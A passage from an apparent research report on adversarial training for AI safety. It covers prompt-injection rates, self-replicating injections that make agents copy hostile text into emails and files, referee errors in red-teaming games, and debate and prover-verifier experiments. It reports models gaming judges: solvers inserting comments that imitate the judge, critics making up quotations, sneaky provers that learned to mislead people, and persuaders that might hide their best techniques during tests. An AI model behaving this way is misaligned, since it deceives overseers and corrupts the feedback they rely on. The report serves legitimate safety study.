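Sol isn't unusual in this. On language tasks such as answering questions about a document, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injections failed 3.2% of the time against attacks with fixed goals and 36.7% of the time against attacks with subtly wrong ones. The attacks had an advantage, since the model that generated them could see a correct answer to each task. But they didn't adapt to their target, and they still beat Sol about a third of the time.

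Most of the goals that Wallace and colleagues describe for indirect injections are conspicuous, such as stealing data or deleting files, though a few are subtler, such as adding a fraudulent payment instruction to an otherwise normal document. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to recognise attempts at conspicuous acts better than it learned the general rule that it should not obey text from strangers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) offers some support for this from tests of web agents, including the previous model, GPT-5.5. It allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the attack after each failure. GPT-5.5 failed on 0.49% of tasks when the attack stayed fixed and 65.23% when it could adapt. The adapted attacks succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, compared with 29% when the agent had to take an action that changed something.

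Tests of earlier models partly support OpenAI's account of steady improvement. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4, but GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model, had the lowest rate at 8.4%.

### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI published a post about another discovery from the same programme. Cross (2026) describes the post in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. Some injections made an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output, such as an outgoing email or a file. Another agent that later read that output might do the same, much as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. OpenAI found the first cases on 27 June, about three months before it published them.

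OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and its examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The models were also older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, an attacker in the style of GPT-Red found the attacks in the email and file cases, and both the attacker and its target were based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target.

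The idea of self-replication came from OpenAI, which added a requirement that a successful injection must make the target repeat it where others could read it. The attacker then worked out how to do this. Likewise, in the comparison with human attackers, the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance and GPT-Red supplied the method. OpenAI has now made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, and it expects future models to resist such injections better because they will have encountered them before release.

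## Human feedback as the referee, and its errors

In Redwood's project, people decided whether a passage that got past the filter described an injury. The self-play systems of 2025 and 2026 all run far more rounds than anyone could read, so people instead judge beforehand, when they write the rules and label the data the referee relies on, or afterwards, when they check a sample of its decisions.

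Some teams present needing little human annotation as an advantage. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) advertises "near-zero manual annotation" for a game that starts from 200 harmful prompts in a public benchmark and nine techniques for disguising them. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started from a list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and three security researchers checked the referee's verdicts on 100 answers.

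| System | What decides a round | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's injury filter | People | Attacks and labels throughout |
| MART | Two reward models | About 2,400 attack prompts and a check of the answers |
| Self-RedTeam | A classifier | The reward rules |
| AdvGame | A language model that compares answers | The criteria for each player |
| GPT-Red | Programs, and language models applying rubrics | The rules, the rubrics and spot checks |
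| TriPlay-RL | A model trained on other models' votes | The disguise techniques and a written safety policy |
| ARES | A language model and a reward model | The list of attack components and a check of 100 verdicts |

Each substitute for a live human judge has a weakness. A reward model or classifier extends judgements about earlier answers to new ones, and becomes less reliable as the new answers differ more from the earlier ones. A rubric lets people state their standard directly, but they write it before they see the attacks, and a language model has to interpret whatever it leaves open. A program applies its rule exactly, even in cases its author never considered, where the rule may be wrong. A vote among several models reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the errors they share. An audit uses human judgement, but only on a sample.

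### How mistakes become training

Suppose the defender fails in 0.5% of rounds, and the referee catches every failure but also marks 2% of safe answers as harmful. In 100,000 rounds, the defender fails 500 times and gives 99,500 safe answers, of which the referee wrongly marks 1,990 as harmful. The attacker therefore gets credit for 2,490 wins, and about 80% of them are false.

In general, if $p$ is the share of rounds with a real failure and $f$ the share of safe answers wrongly marked harmful, the false share of wins is

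$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+p}$$

With $f$ fixed at 2%, the false share depends on how good the defender already is:

| Rounds with a real failure | Real wins per 100,000 rounds | False wins | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30,000 | 1,400 | 4% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1,990 | 80% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 1,999 | 98% |

A referee that works well early in training can become a poor one later without changing. Even a perfect defender would appear to fail in 2% of rounds.

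These figures assume the errors are spread evenly. In practice they cluster, and reinforcement learning steers the attacker toward the clusters because it strengthens whatever wins. Suppose that for one odd kind of prompt, the referee wrongly marks 30% of safe answers as harmful. The attacker then wins about 12 times as often with such a prompt as with an ordinary one. If it uses this kind of prompt in one round in ten, false wins rise from 1,990 to 4,776, and their share of all wins rises from 80% to 91%.

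The defender learns from the same verdicts. It loses reward for thousands of good answers and can prevent some of those losses by refusing or avoiding the topic, so false wins are one likely source of over-refusal. Numeric scores have the same problem as yes-or-no verdicts. In the game that Zheng and colleagues designed, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses on the reward model's score, so it is rewarded for finding any prompt whose good answers the reward model scores too low.

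### GPT-Red's edge cases

OpenAI's attackers found such clusters. In one training task, the defender had instructions to keep a PIN and a password secret and never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program that checked for symbols flagged the Chinese characters, so an ordinary reply counted as a win for the attacker. Whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of emojis. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous edge cases like this. One attacker came to specialise in them, writing short messages with unusual formatting, special characters or several languages.

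Other cases are harder to judge. One defender had to report the first European car brand in the attacker's message. GPT-Red put one brand in a section labelled as a database row and another in a section labelled as the message. It wrote a program that tried five wordings five times each, and four of them worked every time. The defender reported the brand in the section labelled as the message, and the referee counted this as a failure. A person might well have ruled that the defender had read its instructions sensibly.

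The validity checks in GPT-Red's training loop address a different problem. Checks like these would let the request for Chinese through, because it is a valid message. The filter against prompts that already contain forbidden material comes closer to correcting the referee, but it covers only a loophole that somebody has noticed.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on a collection of edge-case attacks. A high score could mean that the model resists manipulation, or that it has learned to interpret rules as literally as the program does. Human inspection can settle individual cases. GPT-5.6's only recorded failure against the human attacks from the 2025 competition turned out to be a grading error. The attackers' only apparent win was therefore false, which is roughly what the calculation predicts for a very robust defender.

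### Harmful answers that pass

The opposite error is harder to detect. Suppose the referee also misses 10% of real failures, or 50 of the 500. The attacker earns nothing for the prompts that caused them, so training discourages it from writing similar prompts. The defender earns full reward for its harmful answers, so it becomes more likely to repeat them. As training removes the other 450 failures, the measured failure rate falls even though these 50 remain.

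People can correct false wins with fairly little effort, because they only have to read the 2,440 rounds that the referee marked as wins. The 50 missed failures are among the 97,560 rounds that it marked as safe. A person who read 1,000 of those rounds at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no missed failures.

MART's results show signs of this error. Its safety reward model was stricter than the human judges at first, marking 31.4% of answers as unsafe when they marked 17.2%. By the end it was more lenient, marking 4.8% when they marked 8.0%. If the judges were right, the reward model missed at least two-fifths of the remaining violations. One would expect this pattern after repeatedly training a defender on answers that the reward model had approved.

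### Keeping the referee ahead

If a fixed referee is the problem, an obvious remedy is to let it learn too. The most ambitious version is a theoretical proposal called an oversight league, which rests on five assumptions:

- Developers won't manage to write down human values exactly before they build very powerful AI, so they will have to rely on an approximate evaluator.
- A sufficiently capable model can game any fixed evaluator.
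- Human judges can't improve fast enough to stay ahead of the model themselves.
- An evaluator can stay slightly ahead of the model while remaining close enough for the model to learn from its verdicts.
- If the model overtakes the evaluator even briefly, it may be able to make its advantage permanent.

In a league, the model and the evaluator train against each other's current and past versions. To keep its lead, the evaluator also trains against simulated future versions of the model, and on inputs slightly altered to cause the largest possible errors. It also learns to reject inputs designed to earn its highest score. An image optimised to get a classifier's highest score for "dog" may look nothing like a real dog. Similarly, behaviour optimised to get the evaluator's highest score may not be good, so the evaluator trains on it as a negative example.

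The edge cases make the second assumption plausible. Support for the fourth comes mainly from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator and a detector of fake images train against each other. The two can improve together, although they are notoriously hard to train and the images can still contain visible flaws.

Even if the evaluator stays ahead of the model, it may be applying the wrong standard. In a league, human judgement reaches the evaluator through a fixed set of good examples that people supply at the start. Many different standards would fit those examples, and competition with the model does not clearly push the evaluator towards the one that people would endorse.

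### What happens without human comparisons

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, tested a small game of this kind. They wanted to keep a reward model useful as a language model's answers drifted away from those people had compared, without paying for new labels. The language model tries to write answers that score well. The reward model tries to score a set of "golden" answers above the language model's own:

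$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model and $r$ the reward model. If golden answers score 2.0 on average and the language model's answers score 1.5, the value is −0.5. The language model is trained to raise this value and the reward model to lower it.

In practice, the reward model trains on two sets of pairs, using the same penalty as an ordinary reward model:

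$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{golden versus own}} + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human comparisons}}$$

The second term keeps it tied to choices that people made. To see how much that matters, the team removed the term and measured how often each reward model predicted human choices on a test set:

| Reward model's training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons for 20,000 queries | 63.0% |
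| The same comparisons plus one round of the game | 66.7% |
| The same comparisons plus three rounds | 67.6% |
| One round of the game without the human comparisons | 56.6% |
| Human comparisons for all 86,000 queries, no game | 72.3% |

Without the human comparisons, adversarial training made the reward model worse at predicting what people prefer, and not much better than chance, because it had trained to beat the language model. With the comparisons, adversarial training gave about half the benefit of the larger human dataset. This usefully reduces the amount of human data needed, although more human data still worked better.

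The game also made the reward model's confidence less accurate. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and people's choices rose from 1.9 to 3.1 percentage points after three rounds. When the team kept updating the same reward model instead of starting over each round, the gap reached 9.3 points, and the third round did not improve the language model.

The golden answers came from GPT-4 because human-written ones would have cost too much. The reward model therefore learned partly to prefer GPT-4's answers, which is not quite the same as learning what people want. It also learned to rank the language model's answer below the golden answer every time, so more of these rankings would have been wrong as the language model improved.

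### A referee trained on other models' votes

TriPlay-RL adds a referee that also learns to a red-teaming game. The attacker, defender and referee start as copies of the same Qwen3 model and are trained in turn. The referee classifies each of the defender's answers as harmful (a reward of −1), a plain refusal (0) or safe, useful guidance (+1). This avoids the flaw in Self-RedTeam's rewards, which favoured refusal over a careful partial answer.

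The referee learns from the prompts and answers that the game produces, so its training data change along with the attacks. For the labels, several safety models vote on whether an answer is safe, and other models then decide whether it is a refusal or useful guidance. Tan and colleagues measured the referee's accuracy on 3,000 examples:

| Size of the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
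| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The largest referee was already very accurate, so training could add little. The smallest was still wrong 44% of the time, yet the defender trained with it also became safer. This referee may have mostly confused refusals with useful guidance, which would do less damage than confusing harmful answers with safe ones, but a single accuracy figure can't show this. The test is also easier than real play, because the team had a model write answers for each class and kept only those that a separate labelling system put in the intended class. This removes many of the ambiguous cases an attacker would exploit.

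Successful attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, with almost no change in its scores on reasoning tests. But the team didn't run a comparison that kept the referee frozen while the other two players learned, so the results don't show how much the referee's training contributed to the improvement.

Human judgement reaches the referee only through a written policy and any human labels that went into the voting models. People give no new verdicts during the game. If the voting models make the same mistakes, the referee learns them, and both players then train on the referee's verdicts. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may amplify errors from one iteration to the next and call for outside validation in high-stakes uses.

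### Repairing the reward model and the defender together

ARES looks for the referee's blind spots directly. An attacker called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, and writes one harmful and one safe answer to go with it. The defender answers the prompt, and a judge, which is another language model, scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Meanwhile the reward model scores the Safety Mentor's two answers. This can reveal three kinds of failure:

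- The defender gives a harmful answer, and the reward model scores harmful content low. Ordinary red teaming is good at finding these.
- The defender answers safely, but the reward model scores harmful content high. The reward model could mislead later training.
- The defender gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it high. Training against that reward model would reinforce the answer.

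After a successful attack, ARES makes each component of the prompt more likely to be used again. A component's weight $w$ becomes

$$\min\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},1\right)\right),\ 0.15\right)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score and $s_{\text{rm}}$ the reward model's. If the judge gives the maximum of 5 and the reward model gives 0, a weight of 0.05 rises to 0.06. If the reward model gives 40, it rises to 0.07. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The search therefore moves towards harmful answers that the reward model likes.

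Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, using the cases that fooled it, and then train the defender against the repaired version. Both stages include ordinary helpfulness data and examples that discourage over-refusal. They tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
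| Helpfulness training only | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| Public safety dataset of 10,800 pairs | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| ARES's attacks, reward model not repaired | 86% | 94% | 9% |
| Full ARES | 95% | 97% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model seems to account for much of the gain on HarmBench. The version without repair used 1,000 fewer examples than the full method's 4,000, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the full method had already reached 91% with 2,000.

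When the team attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous, and the team argues that removing them all would make the model refuse too much. Their data support this concern, since refusals of harmless prompts almost doubled, to 19%, without the examples meant to discourage over-refusal, while safe answers on StrongREJECT rose to 99%.

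The judge is now the weak point, because it determines which of the defender's failures enter the repair data and also scores the final safety tests. If it doesn't detect a kind of harm, ARES is unlikely to repair that harm in the defender, and the tests won't count it. Liang and colleagues argue that there is no circularity, because the judge only helps to find failures and the defender trains against the reward model, but they accept that the judge's ability limits the whole method.

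That leaves the check of 100 answers as the main direct link to human judgement. The three researchers agreed with 96% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts and all of its "safe" ones. This suggests that false wins are rare, but it is weaker evidence about missed harm. Even if the judge had marked all 100 answers safe, finding no mistakes would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The answers it did mark safe were also explicit refusals, which are the easiest kind to judge.

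## Games in which a model tries to deceive the judge

In these games, the players address the judge directly and a player wins by persuading it, whereas the attacker in a red-teaming game targets the defender and benefits only incidentally from the referee's mistakes. People can reward good answers only if they can recognise them, and these games are meant to address that limit of human feedback. A reviewer who misses a bug in a tidy program may prefer it to a messier program that works. If a second model is rewarded for exposing such flaws, the reviewer only has to check what that model points out.

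### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a form of self-play with a human judge. A round goes as follows:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both learn from the result.

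After training, a user can simply take a model's opening answer without running a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each model picks the point it predicts will most weaken the other's case. The debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, and the judge decides based on where that line ends.

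The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the better strategy and training should push both models towards it. Otherwise, the same training teaches both models to lie well. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that competing players can pick out useful evidence for a weak judge. But the players couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a model arguing in words can make false claims.

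### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that debate could let a weak judge supervise much stronger models. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no. Without help, it can only settle a question $q$ by computing $H(q)$. With one adviser, it can settle any question of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)$$

which means that some statement $x$ would convince it. For example, a judge that can't find the factors of a large number can still check them by multiplying. With an opponent who replies, the form becomes

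$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

so the first player needs a statement that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further turn extends the range of questions. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers the whole class that computer scientists call PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

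Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, where there are 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Nobody could check every number up to one with 100 digits, but the debate would need only about 330 halvings.

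The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judge for each problem, whereas a human judge has the same blind spots in every debate. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob needs the right count for each half to tell which half contains the lie. A player with unlimited computing power can work out both counts, but a real model may detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find where the argument fails.

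Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose a dishonest player presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The honest player has to pick a step for the judge to examine, and 99 times out of 100 that step will be sound. The argument then looks just like a correct one to the judge. Because an easily made false argument may be infeasible to refute, debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails.

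Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which changes the second player's job. The first player, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the second, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

In the example, the estimator can defeat the argument without locating the flaw by giving each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, and the judge shouldn't accept it. The prover can dispute an estimate, but it can't locate the false step either, and proving a sound step true raises that step's estimate by only one percentage point.

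However, an honest prover whose argument has 100 true and necessary steps could lose in the same way. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Short arguments, or those with independent lines of support, are more likely to be stable than long ones that depend on every step. It isn't obvious how many of the questions people need help with have stable arguments.

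There is also some experimental evidence against the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives. The reply therefore removes a theoretical obstacle under stated conditions, but it hasn't yet produced a working training method.

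### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most experiments have tested the simpler question of whether debate helps a judge pick the right answer. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time.

Early results with human debaters were mixed, and short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Results improved when only the debaters could see the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued over questions about a short story and quoted from it to a judge who couldn't read it. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and people reached 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

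Debate also beat consultancy in that experiment, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The second result was encouraging because of the worry that more persuasive debaters would mislead judges more often. But the trend was unclear for the strongest debaters, and the model used as judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

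Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again beat consultancy when the experimenters assigned the answers that the models had to defend. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate's earlier success therefore seems to have come more from giving the judge hidden information than from exposing bad reasoning.

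The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and most real advisers are wrong less often. A judge who always believed an adviser that was right 85% of the time would score 85%. Assigning answers is still a useful way to test what happens when a model tries to mislead, which is the case that matters most for safety. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

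Later work helps identify when debate is useful. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy with all five types of judge tested. The best result was 78.5%, from language-model judges given human personas that the debaters knew about. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This limit seems natural, because a critic that can't recognise a bad answer can't reliably inform the judge.

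The most recent evidence about human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read the debate and chose again:

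| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People benefited from debate but not from a single adviser. However, guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 57.6% is still a poor basis for training a model. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

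Voting helped human judges more than adding judges helped language models. No voting or discussion method produced a significant gain for the models. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels. A developer who replaces people with copies of one model may therefore lose much of the benefit of a jury.

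### Training models to win debates

Experiments with untrained debaters can miss the main danger, because a model that hasn't trained to win has had little chance to learn how to exploit the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama-3-8B to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this fine-tuning, it sided with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

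At each turn, the program sampled two speeches for the same side, played the debate to the end after each and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then used a version of DPO that takes account of how much better one speech was. With $r$ for the judge's average confidence, the target probability that the first speech is better is

$$\sigma\big(7\,r(y_0) - 7\,r(y_1)\big)$$

If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is 80%. If they lead to 52% and 50%, the target is only 53%, so a small difference that may be noise has little effect on training.

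Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters earned nothing for helping the judge find the truth. Training a single adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. To see why, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, right half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
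| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage comes from the judge hearing both sides. Replies add little, since verdicts were equally accurate when each side had only one turn and neither could reply. This fits poorly with the original proposal, which relies on refutation to expose lies.

Training improved the debaters, who quoted 96% more words from the story by the end. The adviser seemed to quote less as it trained, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers, which suggests that the advisers had learned what worked on one judge.

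The strongest training result so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't learn. The model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, then played a critic who argued against it. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison:

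| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| A program checks the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between an ordinary judge and perfect marking. This was a gain of only two points, and debate's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability is valuable because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

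The result depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, and they think debate training will lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers add such restrictions. But the cap also stops the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems, which produced more accurate solvers but also critics that fooled the judge with spurious objections.

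Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for getting solutions rejected, so it learned to quibble anyway. Training also overrode an instruction telling the solver to give wrong answers, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. That result is reassuring about instructions, but it is weak evidence about a model that has learned a hidden goal.

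When the judge couldn't reason before answering, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Replies didn't help in Arnesen's experiment, and they may have helped here because a weak judge depends more on the players' statements.

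The team also trained a critic with access to the true answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Knowing the truth and getting a weaker judge to accept it are evidently different skills. All of these results come from mathematics with an AI judge, and no one has tested whether they hold for human judges or for questions about values.

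### Training the judge on deception

In the debate experiments, the judge stays the same while the players learn to persuade it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) let the judge learn as well in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They worked with school mathematics problems and three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, reads a solution and estimates the chance that it is correct.
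- A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Training alternates between the provers and the verifier. The provers write solutions, a program labels each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, and the verifier trains on the labelled solutions. The provers then train against the improved verifier. Suppose the sneaky prover learns to hide an arithmetic error among several lines of tidy algebra, and the verifier gives that solution a 90% chance of being correct. The prover gets a high reward, but the solution then becomes a training example labelled "wrong", so the same trick should work less well in the next round.

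As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. Human judges with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately. Training a model only to get the right answer could instead make its solutions harder to follow. Writing for a small verifier therefore seems to make a model's work easier for people to check too, as long as the model is trying to help.

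The same result is a warning, because the sneaky prover became better at deceiving people even though it had trained only against a small model. The method also needs known answers to label the solutions, which developers have for school mathematics but not for the questions on which they most need help.

*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposed a similar process with people as the target. A persuader would try to convince people of statements that researchers already know to be true or false, using manipulation wherever it works. An analyser would study the transcripts and describe the techniques in terms people can understand. Simpler detectors would then learn to spot those techniques and warn the judges. The persuader would train again, this time against people with detectors, and the cycle would repeat until the persuader found no new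 techniques.

Part of the analyser's job would be statistical. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an argument is deceptive, and the detector reports a technique that deceptive models use three times as often as honest ones do. The chance of deception rises to 25%, which is a good reason to look more closely, though not proof. Developers could also reward models for using techniques that work much better for true claims than for false ones, such as careful deduction.

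Davidson suggests using the same process to protect human feedback through red teaming. A deceiver would try to get people to reward bad work, and the analyser would figure out how it succeeded. This would address a weakness of debate, in which two persuasive models might both mislead the judge and neither would have a reason to explain how.

Davidson is cautious about how well the approach would work. Some manipulation may be too subtle for people to understand even after an explanation, or may depend on a context that the tests didn't include. A model may also manipulate by omission, such as by never mentioning the good points of a group it is trying to undermine, and searching a single answer wouldn't reveal this. A misaligned persuader might hold back its best techniques during the tests. Davidson guesses that the approach might let people supervise models trained with 100 times more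 effective computing power than they otherwise could, but not a superintelligent model. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how it would work for philosophy, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true.

A model trained to deceive is also dangerous in itself. Davidson would keep the persuader in a secure environment and release only the detectors and models that hadn't been trained to manipulate. But the persuader's techniques could leak before the defences were ready. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He pointed out that criminals and political operatives would want the results, and that teaching people to resist a technique may require revealing it.

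This objection applies more strongly to human judges than to the systems described earlier in this report. OpenAI can retrain a model on GPT-Red's attacks before anyone outside the company sees them, and every copy of the model then has the defence. People have to learn one at a time, and some never will. The case for Davidson's proposal is therefore stronger where detectors can provide most of the protection than where the public has to be taught what to look out for.

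## How the two sides learn together: progress, cycles and collapse

Small steps that reduce a model's error usually add up to progress when the task is fixed. But when two models train against each other, each step by one changes the other's task, so the pair may never settle, even if each model always moves in the direction that helps it.

### A game that spirals

In a standard example, one player chooses $x$ to try to lower $f(x,y) = xy$, while another chooses $y$ to try to raise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because neither player can change the product while the other's number is zero.

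Suppose both players adjust at the same time, in steps of size $\eta$, and each responds to the other's current number:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a step. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the players move to $(1, 0.1)$ and then to $(0.99, 0.2)$. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further from it. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the players spiral outward at any step size, so smaller steps only slow the spiral.

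Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this game to explain why image generators and the detectors they train against are so unstable. They compared several ways of taking the steps:

| How the players update | Current play | Average of all play so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Spirals outward | Also diverges |
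| In turn, so that the second responds to the first's new number | Keeps circling at a bounded distance | Converges to equilibrium |
| Both at once, after looking one step ahead | Converges | Converges |

To look ahead, the players work out where an ordinary step would take them both, then choose their real step as if they were already there. This multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ it shrinks by about 1% a step. For players who move in turn, *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves convergence at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps if some equilibrium uses every available option.

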